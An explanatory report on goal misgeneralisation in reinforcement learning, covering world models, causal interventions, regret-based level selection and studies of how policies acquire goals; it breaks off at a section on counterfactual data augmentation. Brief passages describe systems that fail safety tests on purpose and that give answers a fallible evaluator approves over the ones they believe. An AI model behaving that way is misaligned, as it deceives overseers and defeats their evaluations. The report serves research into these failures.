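# Intervening on latent dynamics during training to shape what a policy learns to value

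## What is being changed, and what does it mean for a policy to value something?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts in an environment, a scoring rule gives each outcome a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When the program later meets situations that differ from those of training, what it pursues depends partly on its training experience. A designer who dislikes the result can rewrite the scoring rule, or keep the rule and change the experience by adding records of events that never happened, disturbing the program's internal encoding of its situation while it learns, or altering the laws of the simulated world in which it practises.

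A toy case carries most of the ideas. A simulated mouse runs through mazes in search of cheese, and in every training maze the cheese lies in the top-left corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use nearly the same example, except that their cheese lies there only most of the time. The mouse's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does; strictly, the rule gives a probability to each possible move. The *reward* is the number that arrives at each step, here 1 on reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

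$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.997$, a typical setting, reaching the cheese at step 20 yields a return of about 0.94 and reaching it at step 200 yields about 0.55, so a good policy reaches the cheese quickly. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ onward if the policy $\pi$ chooses the moves.

In the training mazes, a policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the top-left corner make the same moves and earn exactly the same return. The corner is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the maze never produces a training signal against the proxy. A maze is distinguishing, with margin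 $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable return on the true goal. For example, if the cheese is twenty steps away in the bottom-right corner, the policy that heads for the top-left corner earns 0, while the best achievable return is 0.94. If training contains no distinguishing mazes, the goal the policy learns depends on incidental features of the network and the learning algorithm rather than on reward. If the policy then competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

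### Practice inside a world model

Many systems do part of their learning in a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the environment changes under the agent's actions. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit David Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving it in 2018 by showing that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own model generated.

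The standard example today is DreamerV3, an algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, still treats it as the representative framework.

An *encoder* compresses the current image $x_t$ into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A second list, $h_t$, stores information about earlier steps. Together they form the *latent state*, the vector in which the model encodes the current situation. A decoder can reconstruct the maze's walls, the mouse and sometimes the cheese from this vector.

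A *transition* rule then carries the latent state and an action $a_t$ to the next latent state:

$$h_{t+1} = f_\phi(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})$$

The symbol $\sim$ marks a random draw, and the hat marks a prediction the model makes before it receives the next image. These two lines are the *latent dynamics*. A *reward predictor* uses the latent state to produce an estimate, $\hat r_t$, of the reward at that step. All the parts learn together from recorded experience. Training penalises poor reconstructions, wrong reward predictions, and differences between the transition rule's prediction and what the encoder produces from the real image.

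The policy trains on *imagined rollouts*. The algorithm picks a moment from recorded experience and encodes it. The policy chooses an action, the latent dynamics supply the next latent state, the reward predictor scores it, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 steps without any contact with the environment. The objective has the same form as before, with predictions in place of facts:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \hat r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

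Sixteen steps may end well short of the cheese, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the return still to come. *DiffDreamer* writes the resulting training target as

$$\hat R_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\hat V_{t+1} + \lambda \hat R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

where $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and $\lambda$ sets how far the target leans on the critic's estimate $\hat V$ rather than on rewards further along the rollout. Actions that lead to a higher target than the critic expected become more probable. Actions that disappoint become less so.

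The hats in these formulas matter for goals because the policy maximises *predicted* reward. A reward predictor that has seen cheese only in the top-left corner faces the same ambiguity as the policy, since reward for reaching the cheese and reward for reaching the corner fit its data equally well. The rollouts also start from recorded mazes, which all have the cheese in the top-left corner. Without intervention, imagined rollouts therefore give the policy more practice but no experience that separates the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list world models among the places where a policy could train on situations that separate them, but they assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal, which a learned reward predictor may not provide.

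The encoder can lose the distinction even earlier. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent state, which the encoder builds from observations, with the true state of the environment. His extreme case is an encoder that outputs the same constant for every situation, which makes the transitions perfectly predictable but useless. He calls a latent state *control sufficient* if a policy given only the latent state can do as well as one given the full history. In mazes where the cheese never moves, a latent state that omits the cheese meets this definition, yet no policy trained on it could learn to pursue cheese. DreamerV3 has some protection because its decoder must reconstruct the image. Models that learn only to predict rewards and values have less protection.

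Dreamer 4, the successor system, shows how completely a model can replace the environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it from a fixed set of recordings to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The policy first imitated the recorded play, then improved by reinforcement learning purely inside the world model. Whoever controls such a model controls nearly everything the policy experiences during the reinforcement learning phase. The dynamics and the reward can also be changed separately. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that one can redefine the reward for a new task without relearning how the world works.

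### Seeing, doing and imagining

Describing what an edit to such a model does requires a language for causes, and the usual one is the *structural causal model*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it as having four parts: the variables of interest, the background variables that stand for chance and everything unmeasured, one function per variable of interest that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function that normally sets $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

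Seeing that $X = x$ and setting $X = x$ can lead to opposite conclusions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients' ages $U$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with $U \geq 0.8$ and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if $U < 0.4$ under treatment 0, and if $U < 0.4 - \Delta$ under treatment 1. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients receive it, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, 40 per cent would recover on treatment 0 and 20 per cent on treatment 1.

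In the maze, let $M$ be the mouse's position, $K$ the cheese's position, and let the reward be 1 when $M = K$. In the training records, a mouse in the top-left corner always receives the reward. Under $do(K = \text{bottom right})$, a mouse in that corner receives none. An exploring mouse already runs experiments of a kind. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that observed and interventional predictions for an action agree when no hidden factor influences both the action and its result, and a policy that picks its own moves comes close to that condition. But the mouse can set only $M$, and distinguishing the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner requires changing $K$.

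A *counterfactual* goes further than an intervention. It asks what would have happened in one particular event, had one thing differed and the same chance factors applied. Suppose the number of steps a run takes is

$$T = D + U$$

where $D$ is the distance to the cheese and $U$ counts steps lost to slipping. On Tuesday's run the cheese lay 9 squares away and the mouse needed 12 steps. How many would it have needed with the cheese 5 squares away?

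1. Infer the chance factors from what happened: $U = 12 - 9 = 3$.
2. Change the variable in question: set $D = 5$.
3. Recompute with the same chance factors: $T = 5 + 3 = 8$.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the steps abduction, action and prediction, and defines a counterfactual by this procedure. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses the same steps to distinguish all three kinds of question. Skipping the action leaves ordinary prediction from evidence, and skipping the abduction leaves an intervention. If the mouse loses one step per run on average, the interventional answer for a distance of 5 is 6 steps, the average over many runs. The counterfactual answer is 8 steps, because it is about Tuesday, which was a slippery day.

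Abduction is the hard part. It was easy here because one equation had one unknown. In general, *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) explains, abduction means running the model backwards from outcomes to causes, which usually gives a range of possible chance factors with no simple formula. The result also depends on how chance enters the equation. If slipping multiplied the distance instead, $T = D \times U$, Tuesday's run would give $U = 4/3$ and a counterfactual of about 6.7 steps, yet both equations fit Tuesday perfectly. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) similarly warns that a different causal graph or equation would change the result in its income example, where a local man who earns 0.9 would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant. More records of what did happen do not, in general, remove this ambiguity.

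Zidan and colleagues write of "counterfactual rollouts", a common phrase in work on world models, but an ordinary Dreamer rollout is interventional. It draws its chance factors afresh at every step, so it shows what tends to follow if the policy acts a certain way from a given state. For a counterfactual rollout, the model would have to recover the chance factors of the recorded episode and hold them fixed.

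### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" has at least three uses in this field, and a method can change one of them without touching the others.

The value function forecasts return, so after training in the corner mazes its estimate will be high near the top-left, whichever goal the policy has learned. It also doesn't necessarily determine the agent's actions. When Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 acts in the environment, it samples actions from the policy network without using the critic. Forecasting return and choosing actions can also require different information. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compared policies trained on two encodings of a goal, one learned for value estimation and one learned together with the policy. The encoding learned for value estimation was not the best for choosing actions, even where the value estimates were reliable.

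Another sense of "value" concerns choice. A policy's *learned value* is what it pursues when features that coincided in training no longer do. We can test this by putting the cheese and the corner in different directions, with both reachable, and observing where the policy goes.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. It was tested on about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, a junction where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network went to the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the decision square, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. The policy's learned value is therefore a pattern of choices that depends on the layout, with nearby cheese attracting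 it more strongly, rather than just "cheese" or "corner".

The same network illustrates the remaining sense of value, an internal representation of a goal. About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity marks where the cheese is. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive number often sent the policy towards the matching part of the maze.

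That is strong evidence that the channels influence the policy's decisions. But encoding the cheese's position is different from pursuing the cheese, and this policy does encode the position yet sometimes runs past the cheese. Editing the channels also redirected the policy less reliably than moving the cheese did, which suggests that other cheese-seeking circuits remain undiscovered.

The choice test is the most useful of the three for judging whether an intervention in training has changed a goal, because it measures what the policy does and applies to any architecture. However, it must separate preference from skill. For example, in mazes where the cheese and the corner are in different places, a policy might reach the cheese in 30 per cent of runs, reach the corner in 30 per cent, and get lost in the rest. If new training stops it from getting lost and it then reaches each in 50 per cent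 of runs, its success rate at finding cheese has risen by two thirds, but its preference between the two is unchanged. Preference should therefore be measured as the share of cheese among the runs that end at either place, in mazes where the two are about equally hard to reach.

Even so, the test has limits. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe two that apply to behavioural measures in general. A system may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. A system with unwanted goals may also behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, when that serves those goals. This second problem is unlikely in a maze network but is a serious concern with a capable language model.

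In one set of experiments, a language model navigated grids in which a key lay on one of two equally short routes and opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A feature can evidently influence a choice between equally short routes, but this is weaker evidence of a goal than a detour to reach the key would be. A good test should therefore require the model to give something up whichever option it chooses.

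Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more general objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that heads for cheese in a maze might be seeking that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could eat the cheese only later. Testing each possibility takes another experiment, and the list of possibilities has no end. Rajcic and Søgaard add that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that any score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

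The point about granularity is right, and it limits what anyone can claim from a choice test, which separates only the features its designer thought to separate. A policy that chooses the cheese over the corner may turn out to be pursuing yellow things. But we can still use the test to compare two training methods without a complete account of what the policy values. It can show which of two stated features each method's policy pursues, given situations where pursuing one leads to different behavior than pursuing the other.

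### Where an intervention can enter

Researchers can intervene at several points in the training loop. Dreamer 4 already contains small interventions at two of them, though Hafner and colleagues introduced both to improve prediction and made no claim about goals. They add slight noise to the past latent states from which the model generates the next one, so that small errors do not derail a rollout. They also block information about the current task from reaching the model's predictions, so that the task can influence the predicted future only through actions.

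Overwriting activations, as Mini and colleagues did, changes a trained policy's behavior only while the overwrite is in place. Unlike the other entries in the table, it doesn't change what the policy has learned.

| Point of entry | What the researcher changes | What it would mean in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data (counterfactual data augmentation) | Adds training examples that show what would have followed from changed facts | Add runs with the cheese at the bottom right, and the rewards that would have followed |
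| Latent state (latent perturbation) | Makes a random, adversarial or chosen change to the latent state during training | Shift the numbers that encode the cheese's position partway through a rollout |
| Causal links of the model (causal edit) | Changes which variables influence which in the model where the policy trains or plans | Cut the link from "in the corner" to predicted reward and keep the link from "at the cheese" |
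| Action set (superpower training) | Gives the policy, in simulated training only, actions beyond its real abilities | Let the mouse move the cheese |
| Activations of the policy | Overwrites numbers inside the policy network as it chooses | Set one cheese-tracking activation so that the mouse heads for another square |

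## Why do policies learn the wrong goal, and how much contrary experience corrects it?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. First, the policy is optimal for the intended goal in the training situations. Second, in some new set of situations, it is optimal for a different goal and falls far short of the best achievable return on the intended one. A mouse that gets lost when the maze walls change does not qualify, because its behaviour is not optimal for a different goal.

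An older definition of goal misgeneralisation uses a record of the policy's movements. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare two explanations of the record: an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a fixed rule with no goal did. They average each explanation over many candidates. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the policy earns little reward and the record is more probable under the goal explanation. In a small grid, where they could calculate both probabilities, a path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, so the record was more probable under the fixed-rule explanation. The calculation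 is intractable in larger environments, so researchers use the choice test there instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training, they moved it to random reachable places. The policy still dodged the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

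They also trained policies with the coin placed randomly in a fraction of the levels. When that fraction was 2 per cent, the policy missed the coin far less often, and larger fractions helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose maze experiments are discussed below, describe 2 per cent as enough to prevent the failure in this game, and note that nobody had tried a smaller nonzero fraction.

The policy trained without any moved coins still responded to them somewhat. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and theirs missed it somewhat less often. As in the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, the intended goal had some influence, but too little to determine most choices.

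How much the exceptions differ from the usual case also matters. In a maze version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size. Policies trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Cheese two squares from the corner is an exception, but a policy that heads for the corner will often come across it anyway.

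The CoinRun experiments also showed that a policy and its critic can learn different wrong goals. The critic estimated a much higher future return at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images its estimate did not discernibly depend on whether the coin was present. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall", while the policy had learned "go right". Correcting a critic's forecasts may therefore leave the policy's goal unchanged.

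Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for a policy to learn "go right" rather than "get the coin". Training must be varied enough to teach a robust skill, since otherwise the policy memorises move sequences, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Nearly every realistic task meets both conditions. Which goal the policy then learns depends on which is easier to learn, and they expect this to favour proxies, which often rest on simpler features or bring reward more frequently.

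Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about this problem. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. If the training method doesn't favour some of these policies over others, and the two goals diverge substantially outside training, the method may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. More training of the same kind doesn't help. A designer can either bias the learning method towards the intended goal or add experience in which the two goals have different optimal policies.

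### How rare can the exceptions be?

A tie is the extreme case. More often, training contains a few distinguishing situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how many are needed. In their setting, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels (generated mazes) are distinguishing with margin $C$, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$. They scale returns to between 0 and 1.

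Real training never finds the exact optimum, so they suppose that it finds some policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return:

$$V(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{train}}) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

Here $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ is the mixture of training levels and $V$ is the expected return on the intended goal. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one policy satisfies this inequality but pursues the proxy goal optimally after training, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return on the intended goal.

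The proof builds such a policy by having it pursue the proxy in every level. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because 1 is the whole range of returns. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. One maze in a hundred has its cheese far from the corner, and there the best return is 0.94 while the corner-seeking mouse earns 0. Averaged over all training mazes, the mouse loses

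$$0.01 \times 0.94 = 0.0094$$

This is less than half the tolerance, so training may stop with the mouse still running to the corner. If every maze after training has its cheese far away, the same policy loses 0.94 per maze, a hundred times as much.

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 would rule this policy out, because its loss would be 0.047. But a mouse that runs to the corner in two fifths of the distinguishing mazes would lose about 0.019 on average and still pass, so $\alpha > \varepsilon$ does not guarantee the intended goal. The proxy is not guaranteed when $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$ either, because the theorem establishes only that a bad policy is among those training could accept. Which policy training finds depends on the learner's biases. The tolerance is also hard to know in advance, although longer training should shrink it.

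The weakness lies in averaging, which lets many easy successes hide a rare disaster. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst case instead. The *regret* of a policy in a level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training aims to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. In practice, a selection algorithm keeps choosing training levels where the policy's regret is high. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.94 in a maze with distant cheese, so the algorithm will choose that maze however rare it is in the original mixture.

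They prove in their second theorem that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return under every mixture of levels in the space. If the policy can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so an approximate solution has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any maze. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mouse can lose at most 0.02 after training, regardless of $\alpha$. If the policy sees only part of the maze, the bound is looser because even the best policy will have some regret.

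The selector needs to choose levels by high regret rather than low scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the policy earned least. About 80 per cent of the levels the selector stored were unsolvable because walls sealed off the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of those from the ordinary generator. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better.

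### Three maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid environments to test the theorems. Under ordinary randomised training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, the policy needed quite different shares of distinguishing levels in each environment before it pursued the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
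| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a policy that has learned to pursue keys as a goal wastes time on long detours.

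Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the failing policies had kept their skill. The policies still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner, reached the dish or hoarded keys.

No single amount of contrary experience corrects a wrong goal in every setting, and part of the variation comes from how the policy's input represents the environment. In Cheese on a Dish, six layers of the input grid marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When the researchers used a single layer for each, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$. The reward and the mazes were the same, but the dish, which was the proxy, was no longer more prominent in the input than the cheese.

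Longer training helped a little. In the same environment with $\alpha$ at 0.1 per cent, policies from ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower values of $\alpha$, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

They tested two of these methods. One, a form of *prioritised level replay*, keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy only on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method led to the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one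 in 100,000.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers computed with a search algorithm written for these mazes. A realistic system has to estimate regret, which they did by subtracting the policy's recent average return in a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomised training. Suppose a level has three reachable chests, and the policy, which mostly collects keys, reliably opens one but has never opened more. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is about two chests' worth of reward, so the selector skips a level that would have corrected the policy.

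Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tackle this weakness in mazes where only a few levels require the policy to fetch a key and unlock a door. Their estimate compares a run's outcome with the best outcome possible according to the critic's forecasts during the run, so a level can score highly even if the policy has never done well in it. Using this estimate led to harder levels and better policies than using the usual ones. But their tests measure whether a policy can solve mazes, so the results are evidence about skill rather than about which goal the policy learned. Because a critic may be too optimistic about impossible levels, they also give a score of zero to any level the policy has never solved, which could work against correcting a goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze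 with cheese far from the corner, so the rule would discard that maze.

Estimates can also err in the other direction. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that a selector may fix on levels where the policy does badly through bad luck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a problem that arises even with exact regret. Once the policy has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the selector keeps choosing levels where the policy cannot improve further, and learning stalls on the others.

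Selection also cannot help if $\alpha = 0$ and ACCEL's edits only move walls or the mouse, because no distinguishing level ever enters the store. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version in which the last of every twelve edits could move the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, swap which objects were scarce. This version prevented goal misgeneralisation even with $\alpha = 0$, with either regret estimate.

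This last experiment is the closest to the methods this report compares. Moving the cheese is the intervention $do(K = k)$, a change the mouse cannot make for itself (whether to let it do so during training is a separate proposal). The experiment shows that a designer can supply contrary experience that the original environment never produced, and that this experience changes which goal the policy pursues. But the designer had to include the cheese's position among the things an edit could change, and the simulator gave the correct reward wherever the cheese was placed. Some policies from the main experiments also still failed to go to the cheese at some of the 122 cheese positions tested in one maze.

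### Goals learned early tend to stay

The exceptions discussed so far were part of training from the start. A designer who discovers a proxy goal later would have to correct a policy that has already learned it. Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of an earlier goal after training on a new one in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

Brown and Young trained policies to move through small mazes towards an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve policies on a single object, then trained copies of each on a second object, which gave 96 more. They placed all 108 in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which one the policy reached first over 100 runs. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

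The policies chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each policy. As in chess ratings, the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

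The policies' preferences clearly reflected their training history. A policy trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither earned reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, earlier training partly blocked learning of the later goal. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the policy valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than a policy trained only on the red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

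Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. They describe each policy by ten numbers, $w$, and each object by a list of its features, $\phi$. The value of an object to the policy is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ encodes how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The probability of reaching a lone object, rather than nothing, rises with $v$ along an S-shaped curve. Training on a goal object $g$ raises $v_g$ until it reaches a target $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a fitted constant. If that stage runs to completion, the new numbers are

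$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

The fraction contains the explanation. Training changes the policy only in proportion to the gap between the goal's present value and the target.

As a numerical example, suppose that the network learns all features equally well and never confuses them, that the target is 2, and that all values start at 0.

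1. Training on a red diamond splits the target between its features, so red is worth 1 and diamond is worth 1.
2. A red cross is now already worth 1 because it is red. Training on it has to add only 1 more, split between red and cross.
3. The final values are red 1.5, diamond 1 and cross 0.5.

Training on the red cross alone would have given the cross shape a value of 1. Because the policy trained on the red diamond first, the cross shape gets a value of only 0.5, while the diamond shape keeps the value it had already learned. This policy prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it trained on a cross most recently.

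These "latents" are variables in Brown and Young's model of the policy. They are not the latent state of a world model, and the policy does not compute them when it acts.

For the full comparison, Brown and Young added policies trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. Using 57 fitted constants shared across all the policies, the method predicted the direction of preference with 87.71 per cent accuracy, or 79.03 per cent excluding runs that reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28 per cent on the first measure, so earlier training matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87.10 per cent, so order explains little of the overall variation, even if its effect is large in particular cases.

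In the worked example, the second stage never lowers the value of diamonds, because it contains no diamonds. If a diamond is present but unrewarded, the equations gain a term that subtracts the diamond's features in proportion to how often the policy still chooses it. On this account, rewarding the right goal does little to remove a proxy goal when the proxy is absent, so the two have to appear together with only the right goal rewarded, as in a distinguishing situation.

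All these policies shared one network design and one learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each only once. The policies' stronger tendency to follow shape than colour probably reflects that type of network. I think the persistence of early goals is more likely to hold in other systems than the exact numbers are, because other research on continued training has found related effects, but nobody has shown this for policies trained inside a world model.

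### What looking inside adds

All of this evidence comes from the choices policies make. A policy that chooses the cheese may weigh its options by how well they serve a goal, or it may have a large collection of reflexes that happen to lead to the cheese. Both kinds of policy pass the same test in the mazes where we run it.

*Searching for Goals*, a small study of a policy with about 5 million parameters, looked for the difference in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. It used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's activations, to predict which of several goals the policy was currently pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. For example, a policy that has no food and is standing next to a cow is probably about to hunt it, which one can tell from the observation alone. Pushing the activations in the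 directions the probes identified did not redirect the policy.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the policy on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. The researcher concluded that the policy has reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of a general planner that could be directed at any goal.

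The study covers one policy, and a failed linear probe doesn't rule out another kind of representation. It does show why internal evidence is useful. Without a baseline, the accurate probes would have seemed to reveal a goal, as would the transplants if the activations had not been tested first. The difference between a goal and a set of reflexes also affects how far a training intervention should generalize. If moving the cheese during training changes something the policy uses in every maze, the correction should carry over to new mazes. If it adds reflexes for the training mazes, failures should be expected in some new ones.

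Internal evidence can also distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken belief. A mouse that runs to an empty corner may be pursuing the corner, or cheese that it wrongly believes is there. Arghal and colleagues decode a language model's representation of its surroundings from its activations, then judge its moves against that representation as well as the actual map. The same check would be useful for a policy trained in a world model, where encoding errors are common.

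### The test for what follows

We can now ask whether a given method that changes a policy's experience creates distinguishing situations, and whether the reward is correct in those situations.

Many useful changes to training don't separate the intended goal from the features that accompany it. New wall layouts, different textures and noise in the observations can all make a mouse better at getting through mazes, but if the cheese stays in the corner, the cheese's location is still correlated with the corner.

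The reward's role is easier to overlook because a simulator calculated the reward correctly in the experiments above. Friedl and colleagues study question-answering systems whose reward comes from a fallible evaluator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the answers the evaluator would approve, not the ones the system believes. The risk remains if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, because correct answers and approved answers are then the same in training but can differ later. The same problem occurs in language models that learn to please a grader.

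In a world model, the evaluator is the learned reward predictor. Suppose the predictor was trained only on mazes with cheese in the top-left corner. In imagined mazes of this kind, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse collect the same predicted reward. A designer then edits half of the mazes to put the cheese at the bottom right, but the predictor still assigns reward to reaching the top-left corner. The corner-seeking mouse now collects full predicted reward in every maze, while the cheese-seeking mouse collects it in only half.

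## How does counterfactual data augmentation work, and does it change goals?

Counterfactual data augmentation combines parts of recorded events into records of events that never happened, and adds these to the data a policy learns from. For example, a program can combine a record of a mouse moving about with a record of cheese at the bottom right, so the designer does not have to build new mazes with the cheese there. The new records can correct a mouse that seeks the corner only if they put the cheese and the corner in different places and carry the right reward. Most published experiments were designed to show that a policy can learn the same task from less data, not that its goal changes.

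### Splicing records together

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) presents a version of the method called CoDA. It works on transitions, each of which records the state, action and next state for one step. The state must already be divided by object, for example into the position and velocity of each ball on a billiard table.

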